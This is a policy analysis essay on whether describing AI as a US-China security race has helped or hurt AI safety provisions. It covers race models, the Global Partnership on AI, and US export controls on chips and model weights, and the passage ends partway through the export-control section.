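# How framing AI as a security rivalry has helped or hurt safety provisions

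## What rivalry framing is and how it could help or hurt AI safety

Governments and technology companies often describe artificial intelligence as a contest between states, usually the United States and China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing this contest took shape in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2025 the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

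People who study AI policy disagree about how rivalry framing affects safety. Some expect a government that believes it is racing to skip tests, drop rules and refuse agreements with its rival. Others argue that legislatures that fear a rival approve money and legal powers they rarely grant in response to warnings about accidents, and that some of both ends up serving safety. Each side could be right about different rules. Part of the disagreement also arises because people use "security" and "safety" to mean several different things.

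### The terms

Security framing, which describes AI as a matter of national security, comes in two kinds. In rivalry framing, the danger is that a competing state gets ahead. For example, a minister might ask parliament for new laboratories because China is building more of them. In hazard framing, the danger is what the technology can do, whoever builds it. The same minister might ask for the same laboratories because a chatbot could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. That argument applies wherever the chatbot was built, so officials in Beijing have as much reason to accept it as officials in Washington.

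Speakers also combine rivalry framing with warnings about AI's hazards. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke describe a common version, in which American companies tell policymakers that slowing down at home risks a disaster from unsafe Chinese artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. The hazard is real enough, but the companies' remedy is speed, as it is in rivalry framing.

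A safety provision is a rule, test, commitment or institution meant to prevent serious harm from AI through accident, misuse or loss of control. One example is testing whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. A protective measure keeps AI technology from being stolen or used by a rival. One example is guarding the server that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever has them run it. Guarding the weights is useful, but it doesn't prevent harm when the owner runs the model, just as a steering lock doesn't protect pedestrians when the owner is driving.

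Some security measures make AI safer, since a thief who copies a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Others change who might have an accident without making one less likely. Security measures therefore shouldn't all be counted as safety gains. That would make rivalry framing look good by definition, because security measures are what it most readily produces.

### Securitization

Political scientists call the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security threat *securitization*. Ole Wæver introduced the term as part of the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). On their account, securitization begins when someone with standing, such as a president or a general, declares that something the audience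 values faces a threat to its existence, and claims the right to go beyond ordinary procedure to meet it. If the audience accepts this, the issue leaves normal politics, so budgets pass quickly, secrecy becomes acceptable and objections start to sound disloyal. Without that acceptance, the declaration remains only an attempt at securitization. Buzan and his colleagues were wary of securitization and thought that most issues are better handled through ordinary politics.

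*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, applies securitization theory to AI. It traces the "cold war" story largely to officials and commentators who see AI's combined civilian and military uses as the key to national security and to ideological competition. The theory explains why exceptional measures become possible, but not what those measures will be. A government that has declared an emergency may claim the power to inspect AI laboratories, or it may exempt them from inspections they would otherwise face. A second explanation is needed for why a government does one rather than the other.

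### Why rivalry might crowd safety out

Concern about describing AI as a race predates ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished talk of a race from an actual race and warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambitions. They suggested looking for other ways to describe the rush to powerful AI that would favour collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that believing in a race was more dangerous for countries than falling behind, because it would lead them to rush out unsafe systems.

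Rendall and his co-authors assume that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. A race then leaves less time for work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and draws money and people away from it. Racers also keep secrets, so the public debates the risks with less information. And two states that each place enormous value on developing AGI first are little inclined to share safety research, though each would suffer if the other lost control of its system.

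Safety rules can also weaken without being repealed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) examines risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which engineers refuse to approve a system. It argues that officials who raise these thresholds for the sake of the AI race erode long-established engineering principles that many AI systems would fail to meet.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the political argument that a nation must give up safety oversight to win, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He shows that it needs three premises: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes the country more secure on balance. He rejects all three. He counters the first by reporting that the performance gap between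 American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. His case against the second is weaker because, as he notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A car maker adapting to emission limits is only loosely comparable to a company that has to hold back a model for testing.

Even if Abiri is right about all three premises, he has shown only that sacrificing regulation would be a mistake. It would take evidence about particular decisions to show whether governments have made that mistake because of the China argument or would have deregulated anyway.

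### Why rivalry might carry safety through

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She meant it as a criticism, but the tactic can also help pass safety measures, such as creating a testing institute, so supporters of those measures have a reason to use it.

Rivalry framing could help safety most plainly by attracting money. The US Department of Defense's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while officials and contractors were warning about China. Little in those figures points to safety spending, but they show how much a legislature may be asked to spend to counter a rival, and a modest share of such sums would pay for a lot of testing. Under national-security law, a government can also often demand information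 from companies and bring in experts cleared to handle weapons secrets, which an ordinary consumer regulator cannot do. Fear of foreign spies gives companies a reason to build secure laboratories, and a laboratory that keeps out a foreign intelligence service will probably keep out criminals too.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a country far enough ahead can use part of its lead for safety, slowing down at the dangerous moment without losing the race. It can then offer its rivals a safety agreement from a position of strength. As quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". This argument underlies much of the American policy of keeping a lead over China.

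Rendall and his co-authors find several gaps in this plan. China would have to accept the United States pulling ahead, although states that feared a decisive shift in power have sometimes started wars to prevent it. The US government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The second objection seems harder to answer. A lead gives a government the opportunity to be careful, but the rivalry framing that helped build the lead also gives it a continuing reason not to give any of that lead up.

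In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman describe a choice for the United States between pursuing advantage through its own project and building a system of international control that includes China. Abiri's numbers are also relevant to that choice. If technical leads vanish within months, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to get ahead, but a country that is ahead also has little time to work on safety before others catch up.

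### Whether there is a race at all

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a US-China race for AI supremacy "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reproduces the core of the argument. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the stronger versions of the story circulate almost only in the West. Many people who promote the story stand to gain from it through investment or lighter regulation. The actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the fiction could come true if China concludes that it has to race.

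The evidence about China supports much of this. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would require. But this evidence covers only public conduct, and a government could hide a programme, at least for a while. The critics are also not fully independent of each other, since Transformer's article rests largely on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

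Others reply that the advantage at stake makes the contest real, whatever Chinese planners now say. Amadori and his co-authors call this view the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research, and that progress will then feed on itself, so that even a small lead grows until no one can close it. They think the leader can then build weapons and defences that its opponents cannot counter. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage and that democracies need better models than China's to prevail. People who reason this way don't think it matters that China is not yet racing, since it could start late and still affect the outcome.

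People who believe in the contest can still think it dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the prospect of a decisive advantage seriously. They also warn, in a passage that Rendall and his co-authors quote, that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that competition between the United States and China in AI is inevitable for now, and Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader lock in its advantage. Graylin takes a position between the camps in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that the competition is real but that the picture of a single decisive race to AGI is incomplete. The camps still disagree about whether reaching some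 level of AI would decide the competition, and whether China is trying to reach it.

Whether the AI race is real matters less for safety provisions than one might expect. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds", and a safety institute needs both. Lawmakers can cite the race to pass a good safety law even if the race is fictional, or as an excuse to repeal that law even if the race is real.

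### A race between two teams

The best-known formal treatment of the problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

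A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful the follower can overtake by being careless. To get in front, the follower must set its own safety more than Δ below the leader's, so overtaking is worth just under *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the follower gets in that event. The follower stays put as long as

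*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The most safety the leader can afford is therefore Δ/*e*, or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4. The leader can keep its safety level at 0.5 without being overtaken. A follower would have to drop its own safety just below 0.3 to overtake, which would be worth at most 0.3 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.6, also 0.3, so the follower has nothing to gain. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, staying behind is worth nothing, and the follower would do better to overtake at a safety level just below 0.3. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, where even a follower with no precautions could only draw level. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent without any change in technology.

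The same formula gives the leader's safety level for other combinations:

| | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Lead 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

This table supports both camps' arguments. Safety rises down each column as the lead grows, which is Aschenbrenner's point, and falls along each row as enmity grows, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned. Because safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, a policy that doubles both leaves safety unchanged. A policy that doubles the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but raises enmity from 0.4 to 1 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4. Rivalry framing plausibly increases both hostility and support for measures that widen the lead.

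Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. Take two teams at full enmity whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2. Their formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, one in three if each team knows only its own, and five in twelve if both teams know both. The estimates that governments keep commissioning of who is ahead could therefore add to the risk. However, *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only under "high decisiveness", roughly when a small edge is enough to settle who wins. Otherwise, teams may learn that they are far apart and relax.

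The later model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* complicates the lesson about leads. In it, a state that lags far behind, or is only moderately hostile, waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A very hostile state close behind the leader takes the risk of using it before catching up. The shared risk falls if that state catches up, so keeping it just short of parity may be the most dangerous thing the leader can do.

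None of these models includes speeches, voters or laws, which limits what they can show about framing. Armstrong and his co-authors assign capability at random, so no team can slow another by withholding chips, and they give every team the same fixed level of enmity. They also list refinements they left out, including uncertainty about the rival's safety level and a race that unfolds over time. Lawfare, the national-security law publication, has published the broader objection that competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks from leaders to followers.

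The model's most important assumption is that safety always reduces speed, and at a fixed rate. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues instead that safety measures affect the race too little to matter and might even help. If so, the pressure to cut safety in the model largely disappears, though politicians who believe in the trade-off will still act on it. The model also leaves out how rivalry might help safety provisions pass. It treats safety as speed that a team chooses not to use, which is not something a parliament can fund.

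### How to tell what the framing did

The theory, then, allows for either result, and only actual decisions can show which one occurred. Five questions have to be answered about each.

1. Which safety provision was at stake? If the decision concerned only protective measures, it says little about safety.
2. Who used rivalry framing, in front of whom, and when? A speech given after the decision cannot have caused it.
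3. What did the text of the rule or agreement say before and after?
4. What else could explain the change? Cost, lobbying over money, a new government or a general dislike of regulation can all produce the same result with no help from China.
5. Which outcome fits?

There are four possible outcomes for a safety provision. It was *carried through* if it was adopted or survived because the framing won it support or legal authority. It was *crowded out* if the framing got it dropped or blocked, or kept anyone from proposing it. Provisions that no one proposed are hard to find because there is no draft to read. A provision was *narrowed* if it survived but now covers only the risks that count as national security. For example, government testers might still check whether a model can help with a cyberattack but no longer check whether it treats job applicants fairly. Often there will be *no traceable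 effect*, meaning that people talked about China but the rule was already heading toward the same outcome.

Drafts, votes and dated speeches can prove what changed, in what order, and what people said publicly at the time, but not why. A senator who cites China may be motivated by the rivalry, or may have found that mentioning it persuades colleagues. An interview can reveal the motive, and sometimes a clause that was never written down, but the account is shaped by the speaker's memory and stake in the story. According to a report in *The New Yorker*, retold by Transformer, Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That remark is good evidence of what the official came to think, but much weaker evidence of what Altman believed.

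Recollections can also be misattributed when they are repeated. In January 2025, two Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's "high command" had come back to China. Amadori and colleagues attribute the sentence to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Transformer attributes it to the reporters, which fits the wording, since the sentence describes conversations that "we had" with Biden's team. It is a journalists' summary of what unnamed officials said, so it is worth checking against drafts and dates. In the strongest finding, drafts and dates show that a clause disappeared soon after someone with the power to remove it objected on grounds of rivalry, participants who have no reason to agree give the same account, and the other explanations do not fit the timing.

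## The Global Partnership on AI, 2018 to 2024

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an early case of a government citing rivalry with China as a reason to join an international body on responsible AI. The United States stayed out for nearly two years after Canada and France proposed the body. It joined in May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that democracies had to counter China's record of "twisting technology". Enough dated documents exist from those months to check how much effect the China argument had.

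### The panel that France and Canada wanted

In June 2018 Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on AI. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. That December they presented a mandate at a conference of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. In the version that Trudeau published, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request and "guide AI policy development".

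The partnership was a safety provision in that it was set up to study AI's harms, mainly to people's rights and jobs. The eight themes suggested in its mandate included privacy and the future of work, but not accidents with very capable systems or loss of control over them.

By May 2019, most of the G7 was interested in Canada and France's initiative. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, along with India, New Zealand and the European Union. The United States was the only G7 member missing.

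American officials said they feared for innovation. Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, told WIRED in January 2020 that the group "could be too heavy-handed". She also thought it would duplicate work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of advanced economies whose AI principles the United States had already endorsed. Kratsios later said, in Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*, that the original plan was "overly focused on regulation" and neglected research and commercialization. But the panel's advice would not have been binding, and it would have had no means of regulating companies, so the White House must have been worried about its influence.

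Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, tried to use the rivalry with China as an argument for the United States to join. He raised the matter with Kratsios in Washington in December 2019, then told WIRED that countries need common rules "if you don't want a Chinese model in western countries", with AI used to control the population. TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) later summarised this as a warning that the American refusal would help China export its authoritarian approach. O's quoted concern was a little narrower, that Western countries without shared limits on AI might themselves come to use it as China does.

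### The American reversal

News that the United States would join the partnership came on 27 May 2020. Kratsios acknowledged to Bloomberg that the Trump administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements, but said this one mattered as a check on China's approach to AI (Chafkin, 2020, *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China*). The next day he used the "twisting technology" line in an Associated Press interview, carried by Manufacturing Business Technology as *US Joins International AI Panel*. He added that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations. He told Fox News that "the CCP and China will not be able to join this organization" because they did not meet its principles.

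This was rivalry framing, though the hazard it described was real. AI surveillance threatens civil liberties in any country that uses it, and O had argued for limits for that reason. Kratsios associated the hazard with one government and presented an alliance of democracies as the remedy.

The G7's science ministers agreed on 28 May to launch the partnership, and it began on 15 June with 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (GPAI, 2020), the members promised to support AI consistent with "human rights, fundamental freedoms, and our shared democratic values". Neither this statement nor the ministers' declaration names China. The declaration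 (G7, 2020) is a text on COVID-19 with one paragraph about the partnership.

The United States had little to do with the wording "shared democratic values". The draft declaration that Canada and France released in May 2019, before the United States joined, already committed participants to "promote and protect democratic values, processes and institutions". Some signatories may still have meant the phrase as a polite reference to China.

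Other parts of the plan did change between the first mandate and the founding statement:

| | Mandate of December 2018 | Founding statement of June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Analysis to "guide AI policy development" and responsible adoption | To "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects |
| Themes | Eight suggestions: access to data; privacy; trust in AI; its adoption; jobs; law and governance; human rights; fairness and the public good | Responsible AI; data governance; future of work; innovation and commercialisation |

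The task of guiding policy disappeared, along with the theme of governance and law, and commercialisation became the subject of one of four working groups. These changes closely match the American complaints. Kratsios claimed credit for at least one of them, telling the Associated Press that his side had worked hard to make clear the partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The match isn't perfect evidence of American influence, because the 2018 themes were only illustrations and that year's mission statement already included innovation and economic growth.

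### What changed Washington's mind

The China argument was probably not enough by itself to bring the United States in, because the White House already believed in the rivalry while it was refusing to join. The Hill's *Trump tech chief criticizes Chinese surveillance in first major international remarks* covered a November 2019 speech in Portugal in which Kratsios said that Beijing had built an authoritarian state "by twisting technology", almost the phrase he used six months later. On 8 January 2020, two days after WIRED published Parker's objections, Kratsios (2020) wrote in *AI That Reflects American Values* of "technology-enabled authoritarianism in China and elsewhere".

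Relations with China did get worse in between, which may have made an old argument more persuasive. In the week of the announcement, the two governments were in open dispute over Hong Kong, and the United States had just imposed another round of export sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Rémi Quirion, the chief scientist of Quebec, which hosts one of the partnership's two research centres, believed that China's rapid progress in AI had convinced the Americans to work with partners. TNW inferred that Washington had heeded O's warning. Neither Quirion nor TNW took part in the American decision, and no American official is on record crediting O.

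The change of scope fits the timing better, and it answers the objection that American officials had raised. Kratsios pointed to negotiations over the previous year. The group's recommendations had never been binding, but the Americans wanted an assurance that it would stay out of standards and policy altogether, and by May 2020 they were satisfied that they had it.

The pandemic is harder to separate from China as a reason for joining because Kratsios combined the two in his argument. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an extract from his *Wall Street Journal* article of 27 May, contrasts American laboratories using AI to find treatments with a Chinese government reportedly using it to punish critics of its pandemic response. COVID-19 also gave the partnership its launch document and its first assignment. But the pandemic did not resolve the complaint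 that the group would over-regulate, so it seems to explain when the United States joined better than why. The United States may also have been influenced by holding the G7 presidency in 2020, which made it awkward to be the only member outside a G7 project.

The most informed retrospective account is *A new institution for governing AI* (Brookings, 2024), by Andrew Wyckoff, a former director at the OECD. He wrote that the United States joined partly to shape the panel and partly to "create a coalition that would isolate China". This supports the idea that rivalry was a real motive as well as a talking point, though Wyckoff was describing the US government's reasons from outside it, four years later.

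Wyckoff put the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early. He also wrote that American membership led to the change of name from "Panel" to "Partnership", because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. But according to *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020), Trudeau and Macron were using the new name by August 2019, nine months before the Americans joined. The new name may have been an early concession to the Americans, or Wyckoff may have misremembered the order.

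Most likely, the narrower scope made membership acceptable to the White House, and China gave it a reason to make an exception to its dislike of multilateral agreements. The record does not show whether the White House would have joined the narrower body without that reason. There is better evidence that it would not have joined the original one, since it stayed out for months while making the China argument.

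### What the partnership produced

A council of member governments took the main decisions. The OECD hosted a secretariat in Paris, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the working groups' experts. Wyckoff wrote that this arrangement left two countries overseeing all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it.

The partnership had funding problems from the start. To attract members, the founders let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Canada promised the Montreal centre CAD 10 million over five years and Quebec added CAD 5 million, but other governments found it nearly impossible to pay into a centre belonging to a foreign state. Staff turnover was frequent. Wyckoff estimated that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Kratsios's warnings about China brought the partnership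 an important member, but there is no sign that they brought it an adequate budget, so this case does not support the theory that rivalry increases funding.

The experts' work was mostly practical and modest. In their 2022 annual report for GPAI, they proposed contests for responsible AI projects and accountability tools for AI used to pursue the UN's development goals. In a declaration that ActuIA published, ministers that year praised work on data trusts (arrangements for managing data on behalf of the people it concerns), pandemic response and climate change. According to the OECD, the responsible AI group also ran a two-year project to help people running promising responsible AI efforts expand them and share what they learned. Overall, Wyckoff judged that there had been "a dearth of useful outputs". He thought the partnership's clearest success was diplomatic, as it grew from 15 members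 to 29 in four years.

He traced much of the disappointment to confusion about the mission. Many experts had joined expecting to make policy recommendations. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, insisted that they would make policy themselves and that GPAI should supply technical tools for carrying it out. The assurance Kratsios had sought in order to bring the United States in was therefore also a source of the partnership's main weakness. The Americans were not solely to blame, since some Europeans wanted the same limit.

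None of the four working groups focused mainly on the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The clearest evidence is a footnote in GPAI's (2024) merger plan, which lists its expert groups beside those of the OECD. GPAI still had the same four groups as in 2020, while the groups on AI risk and accountability, AI incidents and AI futures all belonged to the OECD. By then the OECD had also defined AI, developed a classification scheme for use in managing risk, and started a project to track AI incidents, without needing a new institution.

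### The merger with the OECD

The partnership in its original form ended over hosting and money. The agreement for the OECD to house the secretariat was due to expire in December 2023, and the members failed to negotiate a replacement. They extended the old arrangement by six months while a working group, initially of 18 members, sought a lasting solution. The group proposed either keeping the structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or merging with the OECD's own AI programme under the GPAI name. The executive council chose the merger in March 2024, and the OECD announced it that July. The plan set an annual fee of €20,000 for members that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget, in place of contributions of €54,000 to the old secretariat. Rivalry with China is not part of the official explanation or of Wyckoff's.

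GPAI's programme has since included more work relevant to advanced AI. At a council meeting in February 2026, GPAI (2026) reported work on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and on the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process. That process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The G7 started it years after the American reversal, and it reached GPAI through the OECD, so it can't be credited to the 2020 argument about China.

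### The cost of leaving China out

GPAI's rules allowed China to apply. According to its FAQ, membership was open to any country that endorsed the OECD's AI principles or an equivalent set, subject to a two-thirds vote of the council. China had accepted principles based on the OECD's in 2019, as a member of the G20. Kratsios's statement that China "will not be able to join" was a political judgement about whether it lived up to such principles. In early 2026, the partnership applied its values test flexibly enough to admit Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 member countries and the European Union, but not China.

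Wyckoff defended small groups of like-minded governments, arguing that they move faster and avoid watered-down recommendations. That argument is reasonable for a club that writes rules, but weaker for the assessment panel, modelled on the IPCC, that Trudeau and Macron first had in mind. Such a panel gains authority when the countries whose conduct matters most accept its findings, and China was already a leading developer of AI. But the original plan also grew out of the G7, and its participants were to protect democratic institutions, so China might well have stayed outside even if Kratsios had never mentioned it.

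China missed little in practice, because the partnership set no safety rules and ran no tests of advanced systems for Chinese companies to join. The greater loss was the chance to form an early habit of discussing AI's dangers in a shared institution. Britain did invite China to its AI safety summit in 2023, but separate forums have still multiplied. In June 2026, as the G7 met in France without China, Quartz (2026) reported that Beijing was calling for its own global AI cooperation organization. There is no evidence that GPAI caused that split, and much larger disputes over trade and technology came in between.

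### An institution without a safety gain

Rivalry framing probably helped GPAI gain its most important member, the United States, but it did not create GPAI. In January 2020, the other six G7 members and several more countries were meeting every two weeks and planning to launch GPAI without the United States.

Framing AI as a security rivalry had no traceable effect on safety provisions inside the partnership. The partnership did lose its mandate to guide policy in the process of bringing in the United States, but the American objection was to regulation in general. American officials did not claim that a stronger panel would let China get ahead. O was the only participant who cited China in an argument about common rules, and did so to call for more of them.

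## US export controls on AI chips and model weights, 2022 to 2026

Export controls on AI chips are the main way the United States has acted on its AI rivalry with China. Since October 2022, companies have needed the US government's permission to sell the most powerful AI chips to Chinese buyers. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to model weights and to data centres around the world, and gave safety as one of its reasons. The Trump administration withdrew the extension four months later, before any company had to comply, and has since licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to China. Both administrations presented their policies as ways to stay ahead of China.

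### How the chip rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which civilian technologies with military uses need an export licence. The controls it announced on 7 October 2022 stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the controls "a genuine landmark" in relations between the two countries. BIS also restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips, so China could not easily make replacements.

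BIS scores chips by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. In 2022 BIS restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections.

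In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the thresholds in force by January 2025. The strictest controls apply to chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a "performance density" (roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test stops designers from avoiding the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. A second band covers weaker chips, starting at a score of 2,400, or 1,600 for denser chips. Exporters can sometimes sell these to China after giving the bureau 25 days' notice.

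Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It scores about 2,370, just below the second band.

The 2023 revision also extended the controls to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Otherwise a Chinese company could have bought chips through a foreign subsidiary, as some had reportedly done. In December 2024 BIS added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on to the controls.

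### The diffusion framework of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the new framework took effect. It required a licence to send advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced models anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based.

| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
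| 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Generally no licence needed | Generally no licence needed |
| China and other countries under US arms embargoes | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |
| Everywhere else | Licences up to a national limit; more for approved data centres | Licence normally refused, unless the recipient belonged to a company from the US or an ally and stored the weights securely |

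The national limit was 790 million points of processing performance from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. An approved data-centre operator could have the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in a country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose those figures to keep such data centres about twelve months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

The framework introduced the first US export controls on model weights. The bureau described the weights control as new in January 2025, and the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* called it the "first-ever". Transformer dates the control to October 2022, but that month's rule covered chips and manufacturing equipment. The framework took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, or until January 2026 for the most demanding security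 conditions.

The weights control covered only closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, and only if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS reasoned that a thief with the weights could more easily remove a model's safeguards, and could copy the weights and send them anywhere, so a single leak could be permanent. It exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, arguing that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. The Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, were to help judge which closed models were weaker.

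The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, set detailed security conditions for overseas data centres. Operators had to store controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave, because an intruder might otherwise copy the weights out a little at a time. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow interface that the operator had reviewed. Outside assessors would check each data centre's security every year. Operators also had to vet their staff, guard the site and have no windows in the main server areas.

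Besides the conditions meant to prevent theft, another made operators responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for human rights abuses, including censorship and unlawful surveillance.

### What officials said and what they wanted

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the 2022 controls. It had concluded that foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use advanced AI to design weapons, plan operations faster and monitor citizens without regard for human rights. At the time, the NZ Herald described intelligence reports that China was using supercomputing and AI to develop hypersonic weapons and to try to break the US government's most secure encryption.

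A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, he called it a national security imperative to secure "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. That aim explains the breadth of the controls better than the military one. Preserving a lead requires covering the whole industry, including chips for a Chinese shopping website, which a rule meant only to keep AI out of weapons programmes could have exempted. American officials countered that civilian chips might end up in military hands.

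The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) also reports that Biden's staff believed America's lead in AI was at stake. They spent two years preparing the controls, although they knew they would have to force allies to comply and might hurt Nvidia's sales. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release made AI a popular subject.

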